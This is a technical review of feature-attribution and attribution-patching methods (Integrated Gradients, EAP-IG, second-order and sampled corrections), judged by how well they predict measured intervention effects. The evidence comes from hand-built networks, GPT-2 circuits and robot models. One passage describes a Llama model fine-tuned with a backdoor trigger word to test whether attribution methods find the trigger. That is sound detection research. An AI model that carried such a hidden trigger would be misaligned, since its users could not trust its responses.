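When an ordinary network processed the whole grid at once, gradients and IG placed positive attribution outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it. But in this setup, the other photographs can influence the network's score. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the second dog affected the score for the first, so an attribution that highlights both may be accurate. Blurring the IG maps made them match the correct photograph much better in this setup, but made them slightly worse in DiFull because it spread attribution onto photographs that had no influence.

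### Counting coloured pixels

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights by hand because a trained network may not use the features its designers planted. They demonstrated this by training a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another at the edge. When shown the shapes separately, the network classified the edge shapes perfectly but did no better than chance on the central ones.

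Zhang and colleagues' main hand-built network counts the pixels of several colours on a dark grey background and identifies the most common colour. A pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, a pixel of a competing colour lowers it, and a background pixel has no effect. The correct scores are therefore 1, −1 and 0. They added channels that react to any other colour and disturb the counts unpredictably, to imitate how trained networks respond to unfamiliar inputs.

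Pure black is one of those unfamiliar colours, although it looks almost the same as the background. The test required an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of at least 0.5. IG and occlusion both passed with the background colour as the baseline, but failed with black.

Painting a background pixel black changes this network's output, so a non-zero score for that pixel may be right for that intervention, even though Zhang and colleagues call black an incorrect baseline. The designed scores describe replacing the pixel with the background colour, so IG's failure to match them reflects a difference between the two interventions more than a fault in IG.

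Tests that remove pixels showed the same mismatch. Among eight methods, IG ranked seventh by the designed scores but first in both an insertion test and a deletion test that used black as the replacement, as we would expect if the ranked scores came from the black baseline. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation with the designed scores was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. In a network without the disturbing channels, these correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61.

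The experiment also tested whether attribution scores had the right signs. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by propagating differences from a baseline, found the right pixels but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. It passed when the test ignored signs and failed when the test counted only positive or only negative scores, so its scores don't reliably indicate whether removing a pixel would raise or lower the output. The black baseline may explain some of these errors, since DeepSHAP used it too.

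A simpler network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. IG was close to optimal on this network, but the test rescaled the scores, and their original sizes are far from the effects of removing pixels. With 100 white pixels, the output is 10. The white pixels are interchangeable and the black ones already equal the baseline, so IG gives each white pixel 10/100 = 0.1 and each black pixel 0, which separates the two kinds perfectly. But removing one white pixel lowers the output from 10 to 9, so the effect is ten times the pixel's score. With 90 white pixels, the output and all the IG scores are 0, although removing one white pixel raises the output to 29.

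### One behaviour at a time

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. They also trained ordinary ReLU networks on the same data. The table gives each method's mean squared error against the correct scores, averaged over five trials.

| Behaviour | Gradient times input, hand-built | IG, hand-built | Gradient times input, trained | IG, trained |
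|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| A category sets another feature's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.084 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.060 |
| A value of zero changes the output | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.345 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Integrated Gradients matched the correct scores on five of the six hand-built networks and had a lower average error than gradient times input on every trained network. The errors on trained networks are harder to interpret because those networks only approximate the rules that define the correct scores.

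For AND and OR, Lee and colleagues' standard is an equal division of the total change in output among the features that produce it, rather than the effect of removing one feature. If all ten inputs are true, each gets 0.2 in both networks. But switching one input to false changes the output of AND by 2 and the output of OR by 0. IG's zero error therefore shows that it divides a joint effect equally, not that it predicts the effect of removing one feature.

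For the category that sets another feature's weight, the standard removes the weighted feature first and the category second. Suppose the weight is 1 when the category is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and both features equal 1. The standard then gives 3 to the weighted feature and 0 to the category. A network that computed $x(1 + 2c)$, where $x$ is the weighted feature and $c$ is the category, would produce the same outputs as the hand-built network for both categories, but IG would give 2 to $x$ and 1 to $c$. IG's perfect result therefore depends on how the hand-built network behaves at category values between 0 and 1, which no real input has.

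The one failure of IG on a hand-built network is partly real and has the same cause as its failure on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - \tfrac12)$ in an earlier section. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10c)$ with $x = c = 1$ and a baseline of zero, the ReLU stays off along the whole joint path, so both IG scores are 0. The standard used for comparison removes $c$ first and then $x$, which gives −1 to $c$ and 1 to $x$. Removing each feature separately from the original input gives −1 for $c$ and 0 for $x$. IG's score for $x$ therefore matches the effect of removing $x$ alone, but its score for $c$ is wrong under either definition.

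The standard can also give an important feature a score of zero. The fourth behaviour represents cases such as a heart rate of zero, which should strongly affect a medical model's output. Lee and colleagues write that such a feature should ideally receive a non-zero score, but their formula measures the effect of setting the feature to zero, which changes nothing if the feature is already zero.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated tables with 20 features, trained a network on each table, and derived the correct scores from the rule that had produced the labels rather than from the network.

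| Task | Gradient times input | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.521 | 0.559 |
| Nonlinear, few relevant features | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Interactions | 0.431 | 0.432 |

The numbers are average rank correlations with the rule's scores. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random noise, so they had learned more than the rule. If they relied on irrelevant features to do so, an attribution that highlights those features describes the network correctly. The low correlations on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about whether IG predicts the effects of interventions.

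### Removing words

Lee and colleagues also tested attribution methods on a language model, and the result is the clearest failure of IG on tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give one fixed response whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. For each method, they measured the share of total attribution that fell on the trigger, using a blank token as the baseline. The table covers the version of the model that responded to the trigger more reliably.

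| Method | Average share on the trigger |
|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.669 |
| LIME (a linear model fitted to altered prompts) | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP (a faster Shapley estimate) | 0.135 |
| IG | 0.040 |

The first row measures influence directly and shows that no single token other than the trigger mattered, but IG assigned almost all its attribution to tokens whose removal had no effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that the path causes this, because no intermediate states exist between two tokens. IG fails in this way on the threshold function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\min(1, 4x_1 + x_2 - 1))$ from an earlier section, but using too few points on the path could also have contributed here. In the less reliable version of the model, even single removals put only 0.078 on the trigger, so we can learn little from IG's −0.006 there.

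IG did better in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. The researchers trained a small module that adds a vector, or edit, to the activation at each token in a middle layer. The edits make the model respond as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or taken one away. IG scored the edits against a baseline of no edits, and the intervention deleted one edit at a time, so the baseline matched the replacement value. For each text, they compared ten edits, five with the largest IG scores and five chosen at random. The median rank correlation between IG scores and the measured effects of deletion was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. Scoring the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53.

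This is good evidence that IG carried information about the effects of single removals beyond the size of the change. But half of the edits were chosen by their IG scores, which makes the test easier because an influential edit that IG scored near zero would enter the sample only by chance. The edits were also made inside the network, so the result may not hold for input tokens.

A variant called SequentialIG should remove the disagreement by moving one token at a time while keeping the others at their original values. By the theorem about one-feature paths, its exact score for a token equals the effect of replacing that token with its baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared SequentialIG with ordinary IG on four text datasets, measuring how far the output fell without the highest-scoring tokens and how well it held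 up with only those tokens. SequentialIG did better on only one measure on one dataset, and it took at least ten times as long. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the tests removed groups of tokens instead of single ones.

In other group tests, IG can find influential words. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy after masking IG's top tokens in HateXplain, a set of posts labelled for hate speech. IG concentrated on explicit slurs and missed words whose effect depended on context. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that all the methods it compared with its own, including IG, did much worse on film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment, than on its other tasks.

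*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can get a better result in such comparisons just because its altered text keeps more of the original than another method's does.

### Removing pixels and changing letters of DNA

On images, IG sometimes barely improves on the plain gradient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tested how well each method's ranking identified the pixels whose replacement lowered the output. In the two versions of the test, the plain gradient scored 6.33 and 5.91 (lower is better), and IG with a black baseline and 100 points scored 6.27 and 5.83. Their uncertainty intervals overlapped in both versions. SmoothGrad did better than both methods, at 6.05 and 5.17. Like the earlier removal tests, this one replaces pixels in groups, so it is weak evidence about single pixels.

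Models of DNA and RNA allow a more exhaustive comparison, because each position has only four possible letters. Trying every single-letter change to a sequence of length $L$ takes $3L$ runs of the model. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* used effects measured this way to tune a variant of IG. To estimate the effect of changing letters to G, for example, the variant integrates gradients along a path towards a sequence made entirely of G's. The path can stop at a fraction $\beta$ of the distance. The researchers chose $\beta$ by how well the scores correlated with the measured effects of the mutations on 412 RNA sequences.

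Stopping early, at a small $\beta$, keeps the other letters close to their original values, as in a single mutation, but misses any kink that the changing letter would cross later. The approximation's accuracy depended on the model's complexity. According to *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026), scores are also noisy because the gradients describe directions that lead away from valid DNA sequences.

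### What the scores cannot reveal

These experiments leave open whether a better rule for reading the scores could recover the effects of other changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for some questions no such rule exists. Their theorem, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, has three main premises:

- The attribution method is complete, and in an additive model it scores each feature as if that feature stood alone. IG and Shapley values both meet this condition.
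- The question concerns how the output changes as one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value, and the baseline lies outside that range.
- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. Let specificity be the guaranteed probability of a correct answer when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity the same probability for the second. The theorem states that

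$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1.

Functions of a single feature are enough to show why. The table compares three of them at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0 and changes of up to 0.2.

| Function | IG | Effect of resetting $x$ to 0 | Gradient | Change in output if $x$ rises to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| $\min(1.5x,\; 2 - x)$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
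| $\min(x,\; 6x - 4)$ | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The functions $x$ and $\min(1.5x, 2 - x)$ have the same IG score but respond in opposite ways to an increase in $x$. The functions $x$ and $\min(x, 6x - 4)$ have different scores but are identical between 0.8 and 1.2. The proof generalises this construction by showing that changing a function between the baseline and the range of interest can give it any score without affecting its behaviour within that range.

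The theorem covers questions about moderate changes near the input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether the output responds to small changes in a watermark on an X-ray. It doesn't cover the effect of resetting a feature to the baseline, which IG predicts exactly in all three rows. With several features, interactions can make IG wrong about that effect too, but this problem is separate from the theorem.

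Bilodeau and colleagues show that the scores can be uninformative even about a single fixed model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) instead concerns rankings of correlated features when many equally accurate models exist.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and IG may do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a proof and with experiments. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the functions. They also tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. To measure the true response, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. IG was close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing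 on images.

Part of IG's poor result comes from how the experiment interpreted the sign of IG's scores. For $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = -1$ with a baseline of 0, IG gives −2 because the output is lower than at the baseline, yet increasing $x$ raises the output. The experiment took a higher score as evidence that increasing the feature would help, which is a mistake whenever the feature lies below its baseline. This must have happened often with one of the two baselines, the average of each feature. The other baseline, each feature's minimum, avoids the problem. IG generally did better with that baseline but was still often close to guessing, so the sign can't explain everything.

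### Asking the model directly

Despite the theorem, we can measure the effect of changing a feature by running the model on the changed input. For example, two forward passes give the exact change in output when $x$ rises from 1 to 1.2. IG would give the same number with a baseline that differs only in this feature. This doesn't violate the theorem because the baseline now lies within the range.

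Answering a question about a whole range of feature values takes more runs. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by at least 0.01 at any point as a feature increases by up to 0.05. Assume also that the output never changes faster than the feature. If the change reaches 0.01, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. Testing eleven random values in the range would then detect a change with a probability of at least 91%, and would never falsely detect one in a model that ignores the feature.

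The number of runs grows exponentially if several features may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar guarantee for ten pixels of a watermark takes about 20,000 runs. Direct queries are therefore most practical when someone can specify which change they want to test.

### Failures of method and mismatched questions

IG clearly improves on plain gradients in *XAI-Units*, where the standard involves switching features off completely, but it often does worse than plain gradients in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, which changed features by at most a tenth of their range. Each method does better on the size of change it was designed to describe, so neither result shows that one is more faithful in general.

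Some of these failures disappear when IG's baseline and output match the intervention. Examples are the failure with the black baseline in *AttributionLab* and the sign of IG for features below their average. Even with a matching baseline and output, IG misses the feature that cancels another, and in the counting network it scores white pixels at a tenth of the effect of removing them. IG can also miss a single word that the model depends on, such as the trigger word, even though removing the tokens one at a time found it in every prompt. This failure probably isn't due to a mismatched baseline either, since removing the word and blanking the whole prompt should both prevent the fixed response.

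## Experiments on internal components

Researchers can intervene separately on every component of a small language model, because the model runs fast and they can get a replacement value for each component by running the model on another ordinary sentence. One experiment with 144 attention heads and 50 prompts gives 7,200 exact effects to compare with gradient estimates.

### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

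A typical experiment uses two prompts. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", so it gives little indication of whether "Mary" or "John" should come next. The output $M$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". On prompts of this kind, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measured an average $M$ in GPT-2 small of 3.80 for clean prompts and 0.03 for corrupted ones.

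In activation patching, the experimenter runs the clean prompt, overwrites one component's activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from the corrupted prompt, as in the earlier example with "The manager", and recomputes everything downstream. The effect is the patched output minus the clean one:

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

Papers on patching usually subtract in this order, so a positive effect means patching raised the output. Some experiments start from the corrupted prompt and restore a clean activation instead. The size of the effect can differ because the other components then have their corrupted values.

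Attribution patching estimates $\Delta$ from the gradient at the clean activation. With $\delta = a' - a$ for the change,

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a)\cdot\delta$$

An activation is usually a vector, so the dot product sums the contributions of its coordinates. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimates for all components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied attribution patching to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 edges, and patching them all takes one intervention per edge for each prompt.

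Both methods use the same replacement value and leave the other components unpatched, so a mismatched baseline, as in some of the *FlyHack* comparisons, can't explain a disagreement between them. Apart from numerical error, the estimate can be wrong only if the output changes nonlinearly as the activation moves from $a$ to $a'$.

Attribution patching fails completely with some outputs, such as the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original ones, which researchers sometimes use to measure effects. Syed and colleagues point out that this divergence is zero for the unpatched model and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Attribution patching therefore estimates an effect of zero for every component, whatever the measured effects are.

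### Poor estimates that find good circuits

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with measured effects on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. They read the slope as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two, but scatter alone could produce it. A fitted line's slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, close to the slope itself, so the estimates and the measured effects must have had almost the same spread.

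The largest overestimates occurred because the gradient gives only the initial slope, and the output did not keep rising at that rate. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved one edge's activation from its clean to its corrupted value, the output rose steeply and then began to level off.

Yet the estimates were good at finding circuits, the small sets of edges that perform a task. On two of three tasks, keeping the edges with the highest estimates recovered the circuits researchers had already identified better than ACDC, an automated search that runs actual interventions. This is consistent with the weak correlation because recovering a circuit only requires its edges to score higher than the rest, even if the sizes of the scores are wrong.

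Missing an important component is a more serious error for this purpose. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways attribution patching can miss components with large effects. Zhang and Wang describe these as cancellation between contributions and a mismatch of activation regions, where patching takes the activation outside the region that the gradient describes. The variant AtP\* adds a remedy for each, and Kramár and colleagues also give a way to bound the probability that it still misses such a component. Even without the remedies, attribution patching significantly outperformed the other fast approximations they tried.

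Hanna and colleagues tried to improve the estimates with Integrated Gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the word embeddings $z'$ of the corrupted prompt with the embeddings $z$ of the clean one and averages the gradient over $m$ blends. The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Bigl(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Bigr)$$

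where $z'_u - z_u$ is the change in $u$'s output, $L$ is the loss ($-M$) and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. This is a joint path, because all the components change as the embeddings change. The internal activations need not move in straight lines, however, so completeness doesn't generally hold for the edges.

Hanna and colleagues compared these scores with the measured effects of all the edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's errors were generally slightly smaller than the plain gradient's, but the improvement was tiny compared with the errors. EAP-IG's Pearson correlation with the measured effects was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than the plain gradient's. But its ranking of all edges matched the true ranking less well by Kendall's correlation, which checks the order of every pair. EAP-IG still usually found more faithful circuits. Hanna and colleagues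 call a circuit faithful if the model behaves the same when all edges outside the circuit carry their corrupted activations.

An example with five edges shows how smaller errors, a worse ranking and a better circuit can occur together:

| Edge | Measured effect | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
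| Mean error | | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Kendall correlation | | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Unlike estimate A, estimate B identifies the most important edge, but it puts the three unimportant edges in the wrong order, which lowers its Kendall correlation. With 32,491 edges, 99.7% of pairs contain none of the top 50, so Kendall's correlation depends almost entirely on edges that a small circuit leaves out. EAP-IG's top edges overlapped with the true top edges more than the plain gradient's did, but only for about the first 50.

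Whether a circuit works can depend on a few edges. On a subject-verb agreement task, selecting edges by the plain gradient missed the one from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, and the resulting circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges.

The circuit test also replaces thousands of activations together, so its result depends on interactions that no single-edge effect measures. On a task that involves naming an item's category, such as gems for diamonds, one version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges. Circuits chosen by exact single-edge effects did worse. On IOI, however, circuits chosen by exact effects recovered more than 80% of the behaviour, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% when the methods used the logit difference.

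Averaging just two gradients, one from each prompt, worked about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, so accurate integration was probably not the reason for EAP-IG's success.

*RelP* (Jafari et al., 2025) changes the backward pass instead of adding points on a path. It replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network using fixed rules for each layer. Across 100 IOI prompts and eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, RelP scores correlated better with activation patching than plain gradient scores did, particularly for the outputs of feed-forward layers and the residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output).

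### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang set out to predict the error of attribution patching and remove most of it. If $M$ is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{L_3}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of $M$ with respect to the component's activation, and $L_3$ bounds how fast $H$ changes between $a$ and $a'$. The first term is the error due to curvature at the clean activation, and $\Phi$ is the remainder.

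The correction adds the first term to the estimate. The full Hessian would take too much memory to store, but the formula uses only the product $H\delta$, which a second backward pass computes. For a large change, the multi-step version divides the change into $K$ equal steps and applies the corrected formula at the start of each. This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

Suppose $M(a) = a^3$ and $a$ is patched from 1 to 2. The measured effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient at 1 is 3, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 3. The second derivative at 1 is 6, and adding half of it corrects the estimate to 6. Splitting the change into five equal steps and applying the same correction at each step gives 6.96.

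The reliability score compares the size of the correction with the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

In the example, the score is 3/3 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

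For one head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names, the correction improves the estimate but leaves it well below the measured effect. That effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates it at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, while the corrected estimate of 0.404 ranks it 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, far above the threshold, but the original estimate's actual error is 3.4 times the estimate itself, so the remainder must be large here.

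Zhang and Wang suggest computing the score for every component and correcting only those it flags, which they report gives 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score already includes the product $H\delta$, so once it has been computed, the one-step correction takes no further computation. The score can save computation only if it is used to choose which components get the multi-step correction or an actual intervention.

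### Results across models

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest measured effects and divided it by the range of measured effects. The table gives this error in percent for seven of their fourteen combinations of model and task. In the greater-than task, the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt, and in the factual task, it must recall facts. Per-head IG uses ten points.

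| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Per-head IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not feasible |
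| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not feasible |

The five-step correction improved on attribution patching in every row, and it removed about 80% or more of the error on three of the four IOI rows. On Pythia-410M, the activations changed so much that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

In a separate test on the attention heads of Pythia-410M, attribution patching had an error of 4.4%, AtP\* had 2.9% and the one-step correction had 1.0%. Zhang and Wang had to reimplement AtP\* from its description, so the 2.9% figure is weaker evidence about the original method.

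They attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component rather than to the component's own nonlinearity. This is plausible for attention heads, because they patched each head's output after its attention calculation. For neurons, their results suggest the opposite. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they patched neurons just before the activation function and 4.3% just after it. The network downstream is the same in both cases, so most of the 35.2% probably comes from the activation function.

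Their evidence against this explanation is that the curvature of a neuron's activation function hardly correlates with the curvature of the output (0.04). But that comparison omits a factor. If the neuron computes $f(z)$ and the rest of the network computes $N(f(z))$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = N'(f(z))\,f''(z) + N''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2$$

The neuron's own curvature $f''(z)$ is multiplied by the downstream gradient $N'$, which can differ in size and sign between neurons. So $f''(z)$ alone could correlate poorly with the total error even if curvature caused nearly all of it.

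### One head at a time or all at once

The IG column in the table is for a version of IG that moves one head's activation from $a$ to $a'$ and keeps the rest of the prompt's computation as in the clean run. Its exact integral equals the measured effect, by the theorem about one-feature paths. EAP-IG moves all components together, so its scores include interactions and may not approach the measured effects, no matter how many points it uses.

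The second-order correction can go wrong in the same way. Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that computes $H\delta$ once for all components together and then reads off a correction for each. Component $i$ would then receive

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other component $j$. For $M = x_1x_2$, patched from (1, 1) to (0, 0), this adds ½ to a correct estimate of −1 and produces −½, the same as IG on the joint path. The effect of a single patch requires only the term with $j = i$, which in general means a separate product for each component. For the circuit comparisons below, Zhang and Wang computed these products separately.

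The error of per-head IG should shrink as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M's IOI task it rose from 17.26% with 10 points to 18.47% with 35, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem. On the factual tasks, IG and the five-step correction had almost identical errors, about 32%, 41% and 64% for three models. This could happen if both methods had nearly converged to the same value, but the measured intervention differed in some detail from the change along the path. Zhang and Wang treat per-head IG as the upper limit on accuracy and don't explain the remaining error. When only one component moves, the completeness residual equals the error, so checking why it stays large would be a good way to find the cause. Until the cause is known, the factual rows are poor evidence of how accurate either method can be.

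More accurate single-edge estimates usually led to better circuits. Zhang and Wang used a public benchmark to score circuits by how much of the model's performance they recovered and how closely they matched the full model's behaviour. The five-step correction beat both the plain gradient and EAP-IG on both scores in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was IOI on Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 on recovery and the five-step correction scored 2.15. So a joint path isn't always better for choosing groups of edges, even though a circuit test replaces many edges together.

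### When the second derivative is zero

The formula for the error assumes that $M$ is twice differentiable between $a$ and $a'$ and that its second derivative doesn't change too fast. A ReLU violates this assumption. Let $M(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and patch in both directions across the kink:

| Patch | Measured effect | Gradient estimate | Second derivative | Corrected estimate | Reliability score |
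|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| 2 to −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

In the first row, the clean activation lies in the flat region, so neither derivative reflects the rise beyond zero. Zhang and Wang's method for selecting components treats the score as infinite if the estimate is zero, so it would at least flag this case. It would not flag the second row, where the score of 0 suggests a perfect estimate but the error is half the measured effect.

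Taking several steps helps because some of them start on the other side of the kink. Five steps give 1.8 for the first patch and −2.4 for the second. The exact one-component IG integral gives the correct value for both patches.

The models in Zhang and Wang's experiments use smooth activation functions, such as GeLU, which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. Smooth functions satisfy the assumption, but the one-step correction can still be very inaccurate for them. If $M$ is a single GeLU and the patch goes from −5 to 2, the measured effect is 1.95, while the corrected estimate is about −0.001. The third derivative of GeLU is at most 0.779 in absolute value, so the bound on the remainder is $0.779 \times 7^3/6 \approx 44$, which is valid but far too loose to be useful.

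Zhang and Wang checked the bound on real models by estimating $L_3$ from three points on each path. It held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B. Three points can only underestimate $L_3$, since they may miss a sharp bend between them. A bound based on this estimate is therefore not guaranteed to hold, and its failures don't show that the models aren't smooth.

### Correcting estimates from a few exact effects

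*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang et al., October 2026) presents Guided-AP, which measures the error of the gradient estimates on a sample of components instead of calculating it from derivatives. For each sampled component $i$, one exact intervention measures the effect $\Delta_i$, and subtracting the gradient estimate $g_i$ gives the error, $e_i = \Delta_i - g_i$.

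On a single prompt, many errors tend to have the same sign. The method therefore sorts the components by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and measures a few from each. It adds the median of the sampled errors to every unmeasured estimate. If the sampled errors were −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 and 0.50, the correction would be −0.03, because the size of the outlier does not affect the median. The method uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates and replaces those estimates with the exact effects.

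The natural alternative is to use all the measurements on the largest estimates and leave the others uncorrected. Guided-AP does better if shifting the other estimates removes more error than the sampled measurements would have removed on the largest ones. The table shows how much Guided-AP reduced the average error relative to this alternative at the same running time. It used 256 measurements per layer, although a layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons.

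| Model | IOI | Factual recall | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The sample has to represent the typical component. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the shift increased the average error in eight of nine settings. On Gemma, both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the improvement was mostly in the many smaller effects. Someone who wants only a list of the most influential neurons would gain little from it.

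Because the method measures errors directly, it doesn't require smoothness. It can correct an error caused by a kink, as long as the unmeasured components have similar errors.

A head's estimation error can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured heads on some prompts and used each head's average error to correct its average estimate on others. This reduced the error on factual recall by 75% and 79% in two Qwen models without any intervention on the new prompts. On IOI, the correction increased one model's error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues think selection bias is a likely cause, because they had measured the heads with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt. A head's measured errors may therefore come mostly from prompts on which its estimate was unusually large.

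### The same test on two robot models

Attribution patching can agree closely with interventions in one model and fail in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction, such as by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the part of each model that generates movements, one layer at a time.

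| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

For π0.5, the largest errors occurred where attribution patching got the sign of the effect wrong. In four layers, it estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the measured effects were negative and far larger in magnitude, reaching about −0.35. Sign errors don't fully explain the mismatch, because with them excluded, the Pearson correlation was still only 0.097, though the Spearman correlation rose to 0.251.

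The output was the squared distance between the predicted and target movements, and squaring adds curvature. But Wulff and Cangelosi used the same output for both models, so squaring alone doesn't make the estimates useless. If the prediction changed linearly with the activation, by $J\delta$, squaring would make the measured effect exceed the estimate by exactly $\|J\delta\|^2$. For the reversed directions, the measured effects were instead below the estimates, so the model's own response must have been strongly nonlinear.

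It is unclear why the models differ. GR00T N1.7 receives the instruction through dedicated attention layers, while π0.5 receives it through attention shared with its vision-language part, but they also differ in other ways. The experiment covered only some of the layers, chosen partly using the attribution results, so it is a weak test for layers that attribution patching misses. Still, the difference between the models shows that a high correlation in one model is no reason to trust the estimates in another with a similar purpose.

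### Explaining a probe and intervening on the model

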